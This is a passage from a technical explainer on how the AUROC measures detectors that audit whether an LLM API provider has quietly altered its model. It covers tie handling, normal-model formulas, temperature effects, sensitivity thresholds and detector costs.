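| Losses (0) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Half | 0.86 | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Wins (1) | 0.88 | 1 | 1 |

If ties counted as wins, B3IT on a single prompt would appear perfect, even though any threshold that catches the alteration also raises a false alarm on a quarter of unaltered tests. The last column shows most clearly why a tie should count as half a win. A detector that gives every case the same score provides no information, so 0.5 is the only sensible value for its area.

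Counting a tie as half also matches the average result when random noise breaks the tie. In practice, B3IT estimates the reference from 50 outputs, which seldom split exactly 25 to 25. If they split 27 to 23, three identical new tokens give a distance of 0.46 if they match the more frequent token and 0.54 if they match the other. Scores that were tied now differ, but each is equally likely to be the larger, so the expected area stays at 0.875.

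A program that sorts the cases and moves the threshold past them one at a time can accidentally count ties as wins or losses, because it treats tied cases as if they had an order. Many sorting routines keep tied items in their original order, so every tie counts as a win if the altered cases came first in the file and as a loss if they came last. Processing all cases with the same score together, as in the pseudocode, prevents this. Leaving out the corner at (0, 0) causes a similar error. For the single B3IT prompt, the area then starts only at a false positive rate of 0.25 and comes out as 0.75.

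Rounding errors can also hide ties. In the usual 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1 gives 0.6. Two B3IT scores that average the same distances in a different order may differ in the last digit, and the program will then count a win or a loss instead of a tie. Rounding every score to about ten decimal places before sorting solves the problem.

Averaging over several prompts removes most ties. With five prompts of the same kind, the altered model's average is always 1/2. The unaltered model's average is 1/2 only if each of the five prompts returns three identical tokens, which has probability 1/4⁵ = 1/1,024. The AUROC is then 1 − 1/1,024 + ½ × 1/1,024, or about 0.9995. It would be 0.9990 with ties counted as losses and 1 with ties counted as wins, so how ties are counted now makes almost no difference.

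This figure depends on the assumption that the alteration breaks every tie. Under that assumption, drawing 15 tokens from one prompt would give an area of about 0.99997, even higher than drawing three from each of five prompts. But in experiments on TinyChange variants, Chauvin and colleagues found that five prompts with 10 samples each did better than one prompt with 50.

This is likely because some alterations leave a particular tie intact. Suppose each alteration has a one-in-five chance of leaving the tie intact on any given prompt, independently of the other prompts. A single prompt then gives an area of about 0.90 even with 15 samples, because when the tie is intact, the altered model scores just like the unaltered one however many samples are taken. Five prompts with three samples each give about 0.98.

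In the radiology example, the trapezoidal area for the CT ratings was 0.893. Hanley and McNeil got 0.911 when they fitted a smooth curve, assuming that the reader's underlying impressions followed two normal distributions. They attribute the difference to the five-point scale, since straight lines between a few points run below a smooth, bulging curve. The higher figure describes an ideal reader who could report impressions on a continuous scale. A user of a detector such as B3IT gets only the coarse score, so the trapezoidal area is the relevant figure.

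### Direction and scale

Reversing a score swaps wins and losses and leaves ties unchanged, so the area becomes one minus its original value, or 0.14 in the ten-score example. This symmetry holds only if ties count as half. If ties counted as wins, the example would give 0.88 for the original score and 0.16 for the reversed one, which add up to 1.04.

Distances such as the logprob tracking statistic have an obvious direction, because larger values mean that the two sides differ more. For a similarity between two sets of texts, smaller values mean that they differ more. The experimenter should choose the direction before looking at the results, because reversing the score whenever the area falls below 0.5 makes useless detectors look useful. With five altered cases, five unaltered cases and random scores, the area averages 0.5. If the experimenter reverses every result below 0.5, the average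 rises to about 0.66.

The area depends only on ranks, so multiplying all ten scores in the example by 1,000, squaring them or taking their logarithms leaves it at 0.86. The same holds for any transformation that always turns a higher score into a higher one and is the same for every case.

Capping the scores breaks the condition on higher scores because it makes different scores equal. If a program records everything above 0.06 as 0.06, the unaltered score of 0.07, which was below three altered scores and above one, becomes tied with all four. The count falls from 21.5 to 20.5 and the area from 0.86 to 0.82. The condition that the transformation must be the same for every case is easier to overlook, and permutation p-values violate it.

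### P-values as scores

Some p-values preserve the ranking of the raw statistics. Gao and colleagues' method compares every case with the same 1,000 reference scores, which come from comparing a model with itself, so a higher statistic never gives a higher p-value. With their signs reversed, these p-values rank the cases as the raw statistics do, except that two cases also tie when their statistics fall between the same neighbouring reference scores.

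The permutation test in logprob tracking has no fixed set of reference scores. It derives each p-value from random splits of the same comparison's outputs. Each comparison therefore has its own yardstick, which depends on how widely its own outputs scatter. Two invented comparisons, with one token and three requests per side, show the effect:

| | Comparison A | Comparison B |
|---|---|---|
| Logprobs, side 1 | −1.00, −1.01, −1.02 | −1.00, −1.30, −1.60 |
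| Logprobs, side 2 | −1.04, −1.05, −1.06 | −1.10, −1.40, −1.70 |
| Raw statistic | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Splits with a statistic at least as large | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| p-value | 0.1 | 0.7 |

B is stronger evidence of alteration than A by the raw statistic, but weaker by the p-value. No fixed transformation that preserves the order of the scores could produce this reversal, because it wouldKeep 0.04 below 0.10. An AUROC computed from permutation p-values can therefore be larger or smaller than one computed from the raw statistics of the same comparisons.

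Whether p-values or raw statistics give the better ranking depends on where the scatter comes from. If A compares an altered model with its original on a quiet endpoint, and B compares an unaltered model with itself on a noisy one, only the p-values rank the two correctly. In TinyChange, however, the unaltered scores behind each AUROC all come from one original and share one level of noise, so the raw statistics can already be compared directly. The permutation test would instead rely on an estimate of that noise from 20 outputs, and that estimate varies by chance.

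When the AUROC is computed from permutation p-values, it is roughly one minus the average p-value of the altered cases. The p-values of unaltered cases spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, so an altered case with a p-value of 0.1, for example, scores lower than about 90 per cent of them.

With few outputs, the p-value also has a minimum that limits the area. Three requests per side allow only 20 splits, and the observed split and its mirror image always count toward the p-value, so it cannot fall below 2/20 = 0.1. One unaltered comparison in ten reaches that minimum by chance. Even if an alteration separated the two sides completely every time, it would tie with those comparisons, and because ties count half, the area would be 0.9 + ½ × 0.1 = 0.95. The area computed from the raw statistic could reach 1.

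Ten outputs per side allow 184,756 splits, and the smallest possible p-value drops to about 0.00001. A program usually tries only a random sample of the splits. With a sample of 1,000, many altered comparisons get a p-value of exactly 0, so their p-values don't show whether the logprobs moved a little or a lot. This hardly lowers the AUROC, because few unaltered comparisons also reach 0.

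## How the score distributions overlap

An AUROC between 0.5 and 1 means the two sets of scores overlap, so some unaltered comparisons score higher than some altered ones. The overlap depends on how far an alteration moves the scores and how widely noise scatters them. Under simple assumptions about the noise, a short formula gives the AUROC and shows how it depends on the kind of score, the number of outputs and the temperature.

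### Two normal distributions

In the binormal model, the scores of unaltered language models follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean μ₀ and standard deviation σ₀. The scores of altered models follow another normal distribution, with mean μ₁ and standard deviation σ₁. According to *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* (2018), this is by far the most popular parametric model of ROC curves.

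A short proof in *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) derives its area. Draw one altered score X₁ and one unaltered score X₀ at random. The AUROC is the probability that X₁ − X₀ is above 0. The difference between two independent normal variables is also normal. Its mean is μ₁ − μ₀, and its variance is the sum of the two variances, because both scores contribute noise. Therefore:

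AUROC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²))

Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) that lies below z, so Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(1) is about 0.84.

Suppose a detector's unaltered scores average 0.015 and its altered scores average 0.025. If both sets have a standard deviation of 0.004, the area is 0.96. If the standard deviation of the altered scores rises to 0.010, the area drops to 0.82, even though the averages stay the same.

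When both spreads equal σ, only the separation d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ matters, and the formula becomes Φ(d/√2):

| Separation | AUROC | Area shared by the two bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 80% |
| 1 | 0.760 | 62% |
| 2 | 0.921 | 32% |
| 3 | 0.983 | 13% |

The area shared by the two bell curves equals 2Φ(−d/2). This is also the lowest possible sum of the false positive rate and the share of missed alterations, and a threshold halfway between the two means achieves it. At a separation of d = 1, this threshold misses 31 per cent of the alterations and wrongly flags 31 per cent of the unaltered cases.

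The AUROC is higher than one minus the shared area, because two scores can both lie in the region of overlap and still be in the right order. At a separation of 1, the curves share 62 per cent of their area, yet the altered case scores higher in 76 per cent of pairs.

The formula can also be inverted to find the separation from the area. *Methods to integrate multinormals and compute classification measures* (2020) gives the separation as √2 times z, where Φ(z) equals the area. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues use an AUROC of 0.9 as their standard for good detection. With normal scores of equal spread, that corresponds to a separation of 1.81, at which the curves still share 36 per cent of their area. The conversion is of little use for very high areas, because separations of 5 and 10 both give 1.000 to three decimal places.

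The formula also holds for scores that aren't normal if an order-preserving transformation, such as taking logarithms, makes both distributions normal. This is because the area depends only on ranks, which the transformation doesn't change. The means and standard deviations in the formula are then those of the transformed scores.

### Scores built from absolute differences

The logprob tracking score does not fit the normal model, and the mismatch matters most for small alterations. The score averages absolute differences, so noise alone makes it positive even for unaltered models.

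A single token is enough to show the consequences. Suppose it appears in every response, so no missing logprobs need filling in. Let D₀ be the signed difference between the two sides' averages in an unaltered comparison, and D₁ the same difference in an altered one. Assume that D₀ and D₁ are independent and normal with the same standard deviation τ, and that the alteration moves the mean from 0 to Δ. The detector's scores are |D₀| and |D₁|.

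The altered case scores higher if |D₁| > |D₀|, which is the same as D₁² > D₀². Moving everything to one side and factoring gives:

(D₁ − D₀)(D₁ + D₀) > 0

This product is positive when both factors are positive or both are negative. Each factor is normal with mean Δ and variance 2τ², so each is positive with probability p = Φ(Δ/(τ√2)). This is also the area that the signed difference would reach as a score. The two factors are independent because their covariance is the variance of D₁ minus the variance of D₀, which is 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. The area is therefore the probability that both are positive plus the probability that both are negative:

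AUROC = p² + (1 − p)²

Taking the absolute value lowers the area at every separation Δ/τ:

| Separation of the signed differences | AUROC of the signed difference | AUROC of the absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.528 | 0.502 |
| 0.5 | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| 1 | 0.760 | 0.635 |
| 2 | 0.921 | 0.855 |
| 3 | 0.983 | 0.967 |

Using the absolute difference instead of the signed difference removes little of the area's excess over 0.5 when the alteration is large, but most of it when the alteration is small. If the signed difference has an area of 0.5 + e, the absolute difference has an area of 0.5 + 2e². Halving a small alteration therefore roughly halves the excess for the signed difference but cuts it to about a quarter for the absolute difference. At a separation of 0.1, the area for the absolute difference is barely above 0.5.

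Without an alteration, the absolute difference averages 0.80τ. An alteration that shifts the signed difference by τ raises this average only to 1.17τ, because noise often pushes the signed difference in the opposite direction and partly cancels the shift before the detector takes the absolute value.

A signed score would avoid this loss, but the auditor would have to know whether the alteration raises or lowers the token's logprob. If the auditor guesses the direction at random, the area is p half the time and 1 − p the other half, so it averages 0.5. The absolute difference works for changes in either direction.

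*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) corrects for a similar baseline in a text-based detector. The detector sends each prompt to an endpoint many times, sorts the replies into categories, and compares the counts with the probabilities from a trusted copy of the model. The score is an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is 0 only when they are identical. Even a faithful endpoint tends to score above 0 because the estimate comes from a limited number of replies. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues simulated 20,000 sets of replies from the trusted copy's probabilities and subtracted the average simulated score from the endpoint's score. They kept any negative values because raising them to 0 would have biased their tests upward.

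This correction makes scores easier to read. It doesn't change the AUROC if every comparison uses the same prompts, trusted probabilities and number of requests, because every score then falls by the same amount. It can change the AUROC when an experimenter pools comparisons with different numbers of requests. Comparisons with few requests have a higher baseline, so without the correction, an unaltered model that received 10 requests could easily outscore an altered one that received 1,000.

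### Averaging over many tokens

Logprob tracking averages these absolute differences over all returned tokens. If noise affects each token independently, much of it cancels in the average. The average is also closer to normally distributed than a single absolute difference is, so the normal model is again a reasonable approximation.

Suppose an alteration moves every token by half the standard deviation of its own signed difference. The area is then 0.538 with one token, about 0.59 with five, and about 0.69 with 20. If every token moves by a full standard deviation, the areas are 0.635, 0.79 and 0.95. These areas hold even if some tokens rise while others fall, because the detector averages the absolute values of the differences.

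Averaging over more tokens still leaves detectors weak at finding very small alterations. At a separation of 0.1 per token, using 20 tokens raises the area only to about 0.51. Averaging multiplies the excess over 0.5 by roughly the square root of the number of tokens, but that excess still shrinks with the square of the alteration's size.

Real tokens probably provide less information than these figures suggest. All the logprobs in a response depend on the same sum in the softmax formula, so their noise is not independent. In the extreme case, the noise and the alteration each shift all the logprobs equally, and 20 tokens then provide no more information than one.

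Averaging over tokens also separates the models less well when the alteration affects only a few tokens. If one token moves by two standard deviations and the other 19 do not move, the area is about 0.62, compared with 0.855 for that token alone. Noisy tokens can also reduce the separation because the score weights every token equally. A token with ten times the noise of the others adds as much variance to the average as 100 ordinary tokens.

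### More outputs per comparison

More outputs per comparison narrow both distributions. Suppose that successive logprobs of a token have independent noise with standard deviation σ, and that the detector averages N requests on each side. The signed difference then has a standard deviation of σ√(2/N), so an alteration of Δ gives a separation of:

d = (Δ/σ) × √(N/2)

Quadrupling the number of requests doubles the separation. When an alteration is as large as the noise in a single request, the separation is 1 with two requests per side, 2 with eight and 3 with 18.

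Adding requests on one side only also helps, but only up to a limit. With 10 requests to each model, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.45σ. With 50 requests to the original and 10 to the other model, it is 0.35σ, which raises the separation by 29 per cent. Even an unlimited number of requests to the original would raise it by only 41 per cent, because the noise in the 10 requests to the other model remains.

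Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove a general limit for black-box detectors that use one prompt and only the first output token. They analyze an ideal test that is given the exact token probabilities of both the original and the altered model, and is used to determine which of the two produced n independent outputs. The alteration moves the weights by a distance ε in a fixed direction, and ε shrinks in proportion to 1/√n as n grows. If ε stayed fixed, any alteration would be trivial to detect with a large enough sample.

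For a false positive rate of α, the share of alterations that the ideal test misses approaches:

Φ(Q − ε√n × SNR)

Q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, measures how strongly a unit change in the weights affects the token probabilities relative to the randomness of sampling.

The theorem gives error rates rather than an AUROC, but the area follows from the normal model. If two normal distributions have a standard deviation of 1 and a separation of d, a threshold Q above the unaltered mean gives a false positive rate of α and misses a share Φ(Q − d) of the altered cases. This is the expression in the theorem with d = ε√n × SNR. The two ROC curves are therefore the same, and the best possible area is:

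AUROC = Φ(ε√n × SNR / √2)

The theorem's proof shows why the scores are approximately normal even though the outputs are tokens. The ideal test ranks cases by their log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the outputs are under the altered model than under the original. With many outputs, this ratio is approximately normal in both groups, with a standard deviation of d. Its mean is −d²/2 for unaltered cases and d²/2 for altered ones, so the means are d² apart, or d standard deviations.

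Suppose the original model answers a prompt with "The" or "A" equally often, and an alteration changes the shares to 55 and 45 per cent. One draw from the original has a standard deviation of 0.5, so the separation for n outputs is (0.05/0.5) × √n, or 0.1√n. The ideal test reaches an area of 0.638 with 25 outputs, 0.760 with 100, 0.921 with 400 and 0.983 with 900.

A practical detector would do worse with the same data. If the auditor has to estimate the original's shares from another 100 outputs, the added noise lowers the area at 100 new outputs from 0.760 to about 0.69. If the auditor also doesn't know which token will become more common, the score has to be an absolute difference, and the area falls to about 0.57. B3IT uses such a score, the total variation distance, which with only two tokens equals the absolute difference in either token's share.

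These calculations assume that the outputs are independent. Wu and colleagues warn that caching, batching and session routing can make repeated requests depend on each other. When that happens, the outputs vary more than the formula predicts, and extra requests sent in quick succession may add little information.

### Temperature and tied tokens

An auditor cannot control ε and has to pay for every additional output. The signal-to-noise ratio, however, depends partly on the prompt and the temperature, both of which the auditor can often choose. Let vᵢ be the change in token i's logit per unit of change in the weights, and pᵢ the token's probability at temperature T. The formula that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues derive for the ratio is equivalent to:

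SNR² = (1/T²) × [Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢvᵢ)²]

The expression in square brackets is the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its probability. If an alteration raises all the logits equally, the variance is 0 and the token probabilities stay the same. Tokens that the model almost never produces hardly affect the variance.

Lowering the temperature has two opposing effects. The factor 1/T² grows, which magnifies any change in the logits. But almost all the probability also concentrates on the most likely token, so the variance falls towards 0.

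If one token has the highest logit, the ratio falls to 0 as the temperature T approaches 0, and small alterations become undetectable. This happens because a token whose logit is lower by g has a probability of roughly e^(−g/T), which shrinks much faster than 1/T² grows. If two tokens tie for the highest logit, each keeps a probability of one half at low temperatures. The variance then stays above 0 as long as the alteration moves the two logits by different amounts, so the ratio grows without limit. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues call this contrast a phase transition.

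The table compares two prompts on which only two tokens are possible. On one prompt their logits are 0.1 apart, and on the other they tie. The ratios are per unit of change in the gap between the logits. The areas are for an alteration that raises the leading token's logit, or one of the tied tokens' logits, by 0.01 relative to the other. They describe an ideal test with 10 outputs, calculated from the token probabilities rather than from the large-sample formula:

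| Temperature | SNR, gap of 0.1 | AUROC, gap of 0.1 | SNR, exact tie | AUROC, exact tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 0.54 | 5.0 | 0.54 |
| 0.01 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 50 | 0.86 |
| 0.001 | almost 0 | 0.50 | 500 | 1.00 |

At a temperature of 1, the alteration is almost undetectable on both prompts. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 improves detection by about the same amount on both, because a gap of 0.1 is still small enough for the second token to appear regularly. Detection differs between the prompts only when the temperature is well below the gap.

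With few outputs, no detector is perfect even when the signal-to-noise ratio is unlimited, because an unaltered model can return the same one of two tied tokens every time by chance. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues prove that when an alteration breaks a two-way tie so that the model always returns one token, the false positive rate and the share of missed alterations of any test add up to at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹, where n is the number of outputs from each side. With three outputs per side, the limit is 1/16. The normal approximation misses this limit because it assumes many outputs and a small change in the token probabilities.

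### Equal centres and unequal spreads

A detector can have an AUROC of 0.5 even when an alteration clearly changes the distribution of its scores. Suppose the score is a token's logprob minus its usual average, with the sign kept, and a provider moves the endpoint to a mixture of different chips. The move leaves the average logprob unchanged but triples the standard deviation. In units of the original standard deviation, the unaltered and altered scores both have a mean of 0, but their standard deviations are 1 and 3.

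The means are equal, so the AUROC is Φ(0) = 0.5 whatever the spreads are. *ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence Using the Relative Belief Ratio* states the general rule that, for two normal distributions, the AUROC exceeds 0.5 only if the altered mean is higher. The two score distributions in this example share only 52 per cent of their area. Distributions with equal spreads and a separation of 1 share more, 62 per cent, but have a higher AUROC of 0.760.

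The ROC curve shows the difference. Twenty-nine per cent of altered scores exceed the threshold that only 5 per cent of unaltered scores exceed, so the curve starts well above the diagonal. Because many altered scores are extremely low, only 71 per cent exceed the threshold that 95 per cent of unaltered scores exceed, and the curve ends below the diagonal. The two deviations cancel exactly, so the total area is 0.5.

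*Determining Roe and Metz model parameters*, a paper on simulating radiologists' ratings, calls ROC curves that cross the diagonal improper. It cites Pan and Metz's observation that such crossings do not appear in curves fitted to reliable data. That is reassuring for ratings in which a higher value is supposed to mean stronger evidence of disease, but a very low signed logprob difference can be as suspicious as a very high one.

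*An overview of methods for receiver operating characteristic analysis* (2024) distinguishes a weak null hypothesis, that two normal distributions have equal means, from a strong one, that they also have equal spreads. An area of 0.5 is compatible with both, so it cannot show that an alteration left the scores unchanged.

An auditor can fix this by using two cut-offs and flagging scores that are unusually far from the centre in either direction. Equivalently, the auditor can take the absolute value of the score and use a single threshold. In this example, that raises the area from 0.5 to 0.795, and no other way of ranking these scores gives a larger area.

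Logprob tracking averages the logprobs over the requests on each side before taking absolute differences. If an alteration's only effect were to triple the noise in one token's logprob, the area under the ROC curve would be about 0.73. More requests would not increase it, because averaging narrows the altered and unaltered distributions by the same factor. To benefit from more requests, the detector would have to compare the scatter of the logprobs on each side as well as their averages.

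## What the area shows as alterations become subtler

Almost any detector reaches an AUROC near 1 when an alteration is large enough, but none stays far above 0.5 once the alteration becomes very small. Detectors differ in how small the alteration can get before their AUROC starts to fall. Experimenters measure this by computing the AUROC at each strength of alteration and plotting it against strength.

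The area can fall abruptly on a scale like TinyChange's, where each step doubles the alteration's strength. Suppose a detector's score is the absolute value of one noisy difference, and the alteration shifts that difference in proportion to its strength. Halving the strength three times can then lower the area from 0.995 to 0.54. On a scale of ten or more doublings, such a detector would separate most variants either almost perfectly or hardly at all.

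A published curve can slope more gently because it often averages over several models. If the area jumps straight from 0.5 to 1 on each of five models, but at a different alteration strength for each, the average rises from 0.5 to 1 in steps of 0.1, even though no single model has an area between 0.5 and 1.

### The smallest alteration that a detector finds

A detector's sensitivity is the smallest alteration strength at which its area still reaches a chosen level. All stronger variants should reach that level too, because a single weakly altered variant can pass by luck. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues set the level at 0.9 and compared three detectors on pruned models. Gao and colleagues' text comparison, Model Equality Testing, reached 0.9 only when pruning removed at least half of the weights. The multiple-choice test still reached it when pruning removed 1/16 of the weights, and logprob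 tracking still reached it at 1/1,024, the smallest fraction in the benchmark.

Logprob tracking's limit is 1/512 of MET's and 1/64 of the multiple-choice test's. Both ratios are rough. Each tested strength is double the one before, so MET's true limit could lie between a quarter and a half of the weights. Logprob tracking's true limit is unknown because the scale ended before its area fell below 0.9. Chauvin and colleagues tentatively conclude that logprob tracking is two to three orders of magnitude more sensitive than MET and one to two orders more sensitive than the multiple-choice test.

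These limits are based on areas averaged over five models. An average of 0.9 can mean that the detector works moderately well on all five, or that it is perfect on four and useless on the fifth. An auditor who monitors only one model needs to know which of these is the case.

The factor of 512 also depends on the unit used to measure the alteration. Weight distance, or L2 distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. When pruning removes weights at random, this distance grows with the square root of the fraction removed, so removing 1/1,024 of the weights instead of half makes it only about 23 times smaller. When pruning removes the smallest weights first, the smallest 1/1,024 are so close to zero that removing them adds very little distance. If the weights follow a normal distribution around zero, going from 1/2 to 1/1,024 then makes the distance about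 12,000 times smaller. One detector can therefore look 23, 512 or 12,000 times as sensitive as another from the same two pruned fractions.

### What the detector spends

Across all of TinyChange, the three detectors had these average areas and costs:

| | MET | Multiple-choice test | Logprob tracking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUROC | 0.670 | 0.878 | 0.915 |
| Input tokens per test | 29,000 | 210,000 | 28 |
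| Output tokens per test | 20,000 | 9,900 | 20 |
| Cost per year | $146 | $332 | $0.14 |

Logprob tracking has a larger area than the multiple-choice test by less than the margin of error on either area, but the multiple-choice test uses more than 4,000 times as many tokens. MET uses about 1,000 times as many tokens as logprob tracking and still has by far the lowest area.

A larger budget can raise these areas a great deal. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues varied the settings of several detectors to see how the average area grew with spending. Their border-input detector, B3IT, reached 0.9 at $2.2 a year. At that cost, the next-best text-only method, a version of MET that samples at temperature 0, reached 0.61. It reached 0.88 at $67 a year, about 30 times as much. B3IT was the only text-only method to reach 0.9 at any budget they tried.

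The annual costs published for logprob tracking ($0.14) and B3IT ($2.2) cover different amounts of work, although both papers assume hourly monitoring at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. At the stated prices of $3 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, running a full logprob tracking test every hour would cost $2.84 a year. The published $0.14 is a twentieth of that and corresponds to one request an hour, so an auditor on this budget needs ten hours to collect the outputs for one side of a comparison. B3IT's $2.2 corresponds to 15 requests an hour, enough for a fresh result each time. Ten new logprob requests every hour would cost about $1.40 a year, which makes logprob tracking somewhat cheaper than B3IT, but not by the factor of 16 between the published figures.

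Subtle alterations take the most samples to detect. Leshin and colleagues tested their monitor by making five types of change to a model they hosted. The monitor took a fingerprint of the model's outputs every hour, and it flagged almost every change at the next fingerprint. The exception was a reduction in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, which took 18 fingerprints. This delay is unsurprising because, under softmax, if two tokens have logits 1 apart, the reduction raises the likelier token's share only from 81 to 84 per cent. Even an ideal test would need about 430 first tokens from such a prompt to reach an area of 0.9.

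Some alterations are invisible to a given detector at any budget. Logprobs describe the model at a temperature of 1, so logprob tracking cannot detect a change in the sampling temperature. It also uses only the first token. A provider could shorten answers at busy times by making the token that ends an answer more likely later in the text, without affecting the first token. The area for logprob tracking would then stay at 0.5 however strong the change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, who give this example, consider such changes rare.

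An AUROC therefore depends on the detector, the alteration and the token budget. An AUROC of 0.88 for MET means little without the alterations and the number of tokens used.

### Why training steps are a poor scale

B3IT reached an area of 0.87 for the weakest fine-tuned variants, which had trained for a single step. This is just below the sensitivity rule's threshold of 0.9, so one step counts as undetected if the rule is applied strictly, although 0.87 and 0.90 differ little in practice.

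A single step can be a large or a small change, depending on the method. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues found that low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) was hard to detect for every method they tried. To see why, they measured how far each kind of fine-tuning had moved the weights of their smallest model, Qwen 2.5 0.5B:

| Training steps | Weight distance, LoRA | Weight distance, full fine-tuning | Ratio |
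|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3,000 |
| 16 | 9.5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1,400 |
| 256 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻³ | 250 |

LoRA takes 256 steps to move the weights about as far as one step of full fine-tuning. There is no fixed conversion between the two, because the ratio shrinks from 3,000 to 250 as training continues. A chart that compares LoRA and full fine-tuning at the same number of steps therefore compares changes of very different sizes.

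Chauvin and colleagues explain the gap geometrically. The singular values of a matrix of weight changes measure its size along perpendicular directions, and its total size is the square root of the sum of their squares. LoRA can change a matrix along only a few directions, eight in TinyChange. If a LoRA update reproduces the eight largest parts of the full update and drops the rest, its total size must be smaller than the full update's.

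This explains only part of the gap. In a matrix with 1,000 equal singular values, the best eight-direction approximation keeps √(8/1,000), or 9 per cent, of the size, and it keeps more if the singular values are unequal. Limiting the update to eight directions therefore makes it at most about 11 times smaller in such a matrix, but the gap after one step is a factor of 3,000. Two other causes probably contribute. TinyChange applies LoRA only to the attention layers, while full fine-tuning can change every weight. LoRA also normally starts with one of its two added matrices at zero, so the first few steps at a very low learning rate produce almost no change.

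The learning rate and the number of examples per step also matter. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) detected LoRA fine-tuning within the first pass through 500 examples, or about 16 steps. But each step used 32 examples, compared with one in TinyChange, and the learning rate was 100 times as high, so the same detector might not find a TinyChange variant after 16 steps.

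### Whether weight distance predicts detectability

Weight distance seems a natural replacement for steps, and Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest it as a proxy for how hard an alteration is to detect. Their evidence is that LoRA moves the weights less than full fine-tuning and is also harder to detect. But the distances come from one model, and LoRA also moves the weights in different directions. A stronger test would plot the area against weight distance for every kind of alteration. If distance were all that mattered, the points would fall on one curve, and 256 steps of LoRA would give about the same area as one step of full fine-tuning.

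In the theoretical analysis by Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the separation grows in proportion to the size of the change in any one direction, but the signal-to-noise ratio differs between directions. Some directions strongly affect the output on the test prompt and others barely affect it, so two changes of equal size can have very different areas.

A toy network shows how large the mismatch can be. Its two hidden units turn an input x into 2x and 5x, and it adds these with weights 1 and 3 to give 2x + 15x = 17x. Swapping the two units together with their output weights changes all four numbers and gives a weight distance of 5.1, but the output is still 17x. Raising the last weight from 3 to 3.1 gives a distance of only 0.1 but changes the output to 17.5x. Language models have a huge number of units that can be swapped this way.

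The same mismatch appears during real training. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) tracked the Pythia models, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The study recorded the log-likelihood each copy gave to 10,000 texts and used the differences to estimate the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between copies. Between steps 120,000 and 130,000, the squared weight distance from the starting point grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, while the KL divergence grew only as that number raised to a power of about 0.2. Ten times as many steps thus meant about ten times the squared weight distance, but only about 1.6 times the divergence.

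Kishino and colleagues suggest that many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour, so the weights can keep drifting while the outputs stay nearly the same. The exponent for the divergence ranged from 0.15 in the model with 410 million weights to 0.33 in the one with 6.9 billion, so the mismatch may be smaller in larger models. These findings are from late pretraining, and fine-tuning on new data may behave differently.

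KL divergence has a more direct connection to the AUROC than weight distance has. If K is the divergence per output, in natural-log units, the log-likelihood ratio of n independent outputs from the altered model averages nK. For a small alteration this average is also d²/2, where d is the separation, so d = √(2nK). The best possible area is then:

AUROC = Φ(√(nK))

For the earlier shift from equal shares to 55 and 45 per cent, K is about 0.005, and 100 outputs again give an area of 0.76. The formula does not include the weights.

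However, the divergence has to describe the outputs that the detector sees. Kishino and colleagues estimated from existing texts that the median divergence between a model and its quantized copy is 0.44 bits per byte for 8-bit copies and 0.49 for 4-bit copies. The texts averaged 972 bytes, so the 8-bit figure amounts to more than 400 bits per text. If that figure applied to text that the models generate, an ideal test could recognise an 8-bit copy from a single answer, and 4-bit copies would be only slightly easier to recognise. But in experiments with generated text, Cai and colleagues' classifiers could not tell quantized copies from originals, and Zhu and colleagues found 4-bit copies far easier to detect than 8-bit ones. The models and quantization methods differ between these studies, but an estimate from existing texts cannot replace a detection experiment.

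Weight distance cannot be a universal scale of subtlety, because detectors can find alterations that leave the weights unchanged. A new system prompt or sampling temperature, for example, has a weight distance of exactly 0. Within one kind of alteration, distance is a reasonable way to order variants by how hard they are to detect, but TinyChange publishes no comparison showing that it works across kinds.

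### What an average hides

If a detector has an area of 1.0 on the half of its variants with larger changes and 0.5 on the other half, its average is 0.75, the same as that of a detector that scores 0.75 on every variant. The first detector is ideal for an auditor who worries only about larger changes and useless for one who worries about smaller ones, while the second is equally mediocre for both.

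For variants of one original model, the average area is the probability that an altered case from a randomly chosen variant scores above an unaltered case. That probability depends on which variants the experimenter included. TinyChange has 16 noise variants and 10 LoRA variants per model, so noise counts for more in a plain average over variants. Nobody knows whether commercial providers' changes have a similar mix, and providers have no obvious reason to add random noise to their weights.

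The range of strengths matters just as much. The table shows a made-up detector that separates pruned models perfectly when at least 1/16 of the weights are gone and has an area of 0.5 below that:

| Smallest fraction pruned | Variants | Variants detected | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/16 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| 1/1,024 | 11 | 5 | 0.73 |
| About 1 in a million | 21 | 5 | 0.62 |

The detector is the same in every row, but an experimenter can bring its average area close to 0.5 by adding more weakly altered variants, or raise it to 1 by leaving them out.

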